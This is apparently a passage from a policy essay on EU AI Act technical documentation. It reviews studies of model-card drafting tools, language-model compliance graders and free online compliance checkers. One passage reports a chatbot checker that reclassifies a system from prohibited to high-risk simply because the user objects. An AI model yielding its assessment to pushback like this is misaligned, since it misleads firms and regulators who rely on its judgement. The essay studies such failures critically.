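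When a model card has no section on intended uses, limitations or ethics, the tool in *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) writes one from the cards of similar models. A limitation borrowed this way is shared by those models, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

Two language models that acted as judges gave the tool's dataset cards about 4.5 out of 5 and human-written ones about 4.3. Two groups of data science students preferred the human-written cards. One group gave them 3.6 and the tool's 3.3, and the other gave them 3.7 and the tool's 2.7. If a firm writes its documents with one language model and reviews them with another, it may approve text that people find less useful.

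Automatic drafting saves work, but some of that work is valuable. In *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026), 12 practitioners each filled in a 23-section card about one of their own AI systems. They took 28 minutes on average and described the task as demanding but valuable for thinking about their design. A tool that filled in the whole card would have saved them that time but removed most of the benefit.

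Heger, Marquis and colleagues found that other practitioners answered similar questions without much reflection. The people in Yang's study may have thought harder because they knew that software would compare their answers with five laws.

Drafting tools are most useful for facts that already exist, such as dataset sizes, version numbers and test results. They can also reveal gaps. Toma and colleagues told their generator to write "Insufficient information" where the sources contained nothing, and it did so for results on combinations of groups, such as older women, in 41 of the 48 cards. The developers' own cards lacked these results in 44 cases. A manager who sees that note knows to ask whether anyone ran the test, but a paragraph about fairness copied from elsewhere would hide the gap.

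Current AI agents could also run some of the missing tests. This would help applicants more than better-written documentation, though someone would still have to supply the 1,900 applications and decide who was qualified.

### Language models that check the documents

A compliance assessment can take two and a half days and cost about €7,500 per system, according to estimates cited in *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025). The paper tests whether language models could do this work. Because almost no technical documentation for high-risk systems is public, the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts about invented systems for hiring, credit scoring and other uses. Legal specialists typically rated these excerpts 4 out of 5 for plausibility. A convincing file is therefore weak evidence that the system it describes was tested.

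Three specialists and ten language models then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each system was to comply with a given article of the AI Act. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the specialists' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3-mini was too lenient, scoring above the median on 54% of the excerpts and below it on 2%. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient but worsened its agreement with the specialists on every other measure. The specialists sometimes disagreed sharply with each other. For one credit-scoring system, one gave a 1 and the other two gave a 5.

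Yang and colleagues built a tool that compares a model card with five laws in under two minutes, for about $3. They tested it against three lawyers, who spent nearly nine hours each on 324 comparisons between a section of a card and an article of a law. Its violation scores were within one point of theirs in 94% of cases. But most of these comparisons involved little or no violation, and the tool tended to underrate serious violations. Its legal text also needs constant updating; Colorado replaced one of the five laws the month after the paper appeared.

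The free checkers that firms can find online are cruder. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12, most of them questionnaires and only two based on AI, in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Ten covered the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which include the duty to write technical documentation. In the reports from eight questionnaires, an average of 65% of sentences contained a hedging word such as "may". One chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected.

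Tao and colleagues warn that these tools may create a "false sense of compliance", much as Haddon-Cave did about military safety cases. Some of the tools' hedging is reasonable, since the answer can depend on facts they don't have. Tao and colleagues suggest that a better report would state its current conclusion, the missing fact, and how the answer would change once the user supplied it.

Cheap checkers also make it easier for developers to adjust their documents until a tool approves them, a risk Marino and colleagues warn about. A hundred runs at $3 each would cost $300 and leave the hiring software as inaccurate as before. A regulator could still use such a tool to spot missing items and choose which files to read first, as long as it based its final judgement on test results it could check.

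### How Annex IV compares

Most of the material for the rewritten entry already appears in Annex IV, among items that are much easier to fill with standard text.

| Item in Annex IV | Decision it could change | Risk of boilerplate |
|---|---|---|
| Signed and dated test reports | Whether to release the system | Low, if the figures come from logs |
| Accuracy for specific groups | Whether to release it, and for which uses | Low, once someone has run the test |
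| Design choices, reasons and trade-offs | How to change the system later | High, if someone writes them afterwards |
| Unintended outcomes and sources of risk | Which uses to rule out | Very high |
| Why the performance measures are suitable | What to test, if the developer writes it first | High |
| Risk management system | Whether to release, if it includes limits | High, because the same process description fits many systems |
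| Changes over the system's life | Whether old test results still apply | Low |
| Technical standards applied | Mainly what a regulator checks | High |
| Declaration of conformity | Almost none | Very high, since the wording is largely standard |
| Monitoring plan | When to retest or withdraw the system | High, unless it names a figure |

The general description, which isn't in the table, helps readers find their way around the file but would rarely change their minds.

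Nobody has to connect these items, so the age result could be in the section on accuracy, the employer's options in the instructions for use, and the figure that triggers a retest in the monitoring plan, or nowhere. The manager who approves the sale does not have to confirm reading any of it.

The closest thing the EU AI Act has to a release gate is the set of test thresholds in Article 9, which is outside the documentation annex. For most uses in Annex III, no independent reviewer has to see those thresholds before the system is sold. One strength of the Act is that a complete file doesn't protect a firm from compensation claims. However, the Act doesn't require anyone to record who read the file or what changed as a result.

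The Commission could fix some of this without amending the Act again, because it still has to design the simplified form for smaller firms. For each group of people, the form could have fields for the sample size, the error rate, the use it rules out and the result that would trigger a retest. The first page could list any result that missed a limit, with the name of the person who approved the release and their reason for approving it.

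New fields would add to demands that Raposo already considers excessive. The form could compensate by shortening the entries on standards and the risk management process to a line or two each. It should also accept "not tested" as an answer. Firms will be reluctant to write this, but inventing a figure would mean making a false statement to a regulator. An authority with a hundred files to review could then start with those that list the most untested groups.
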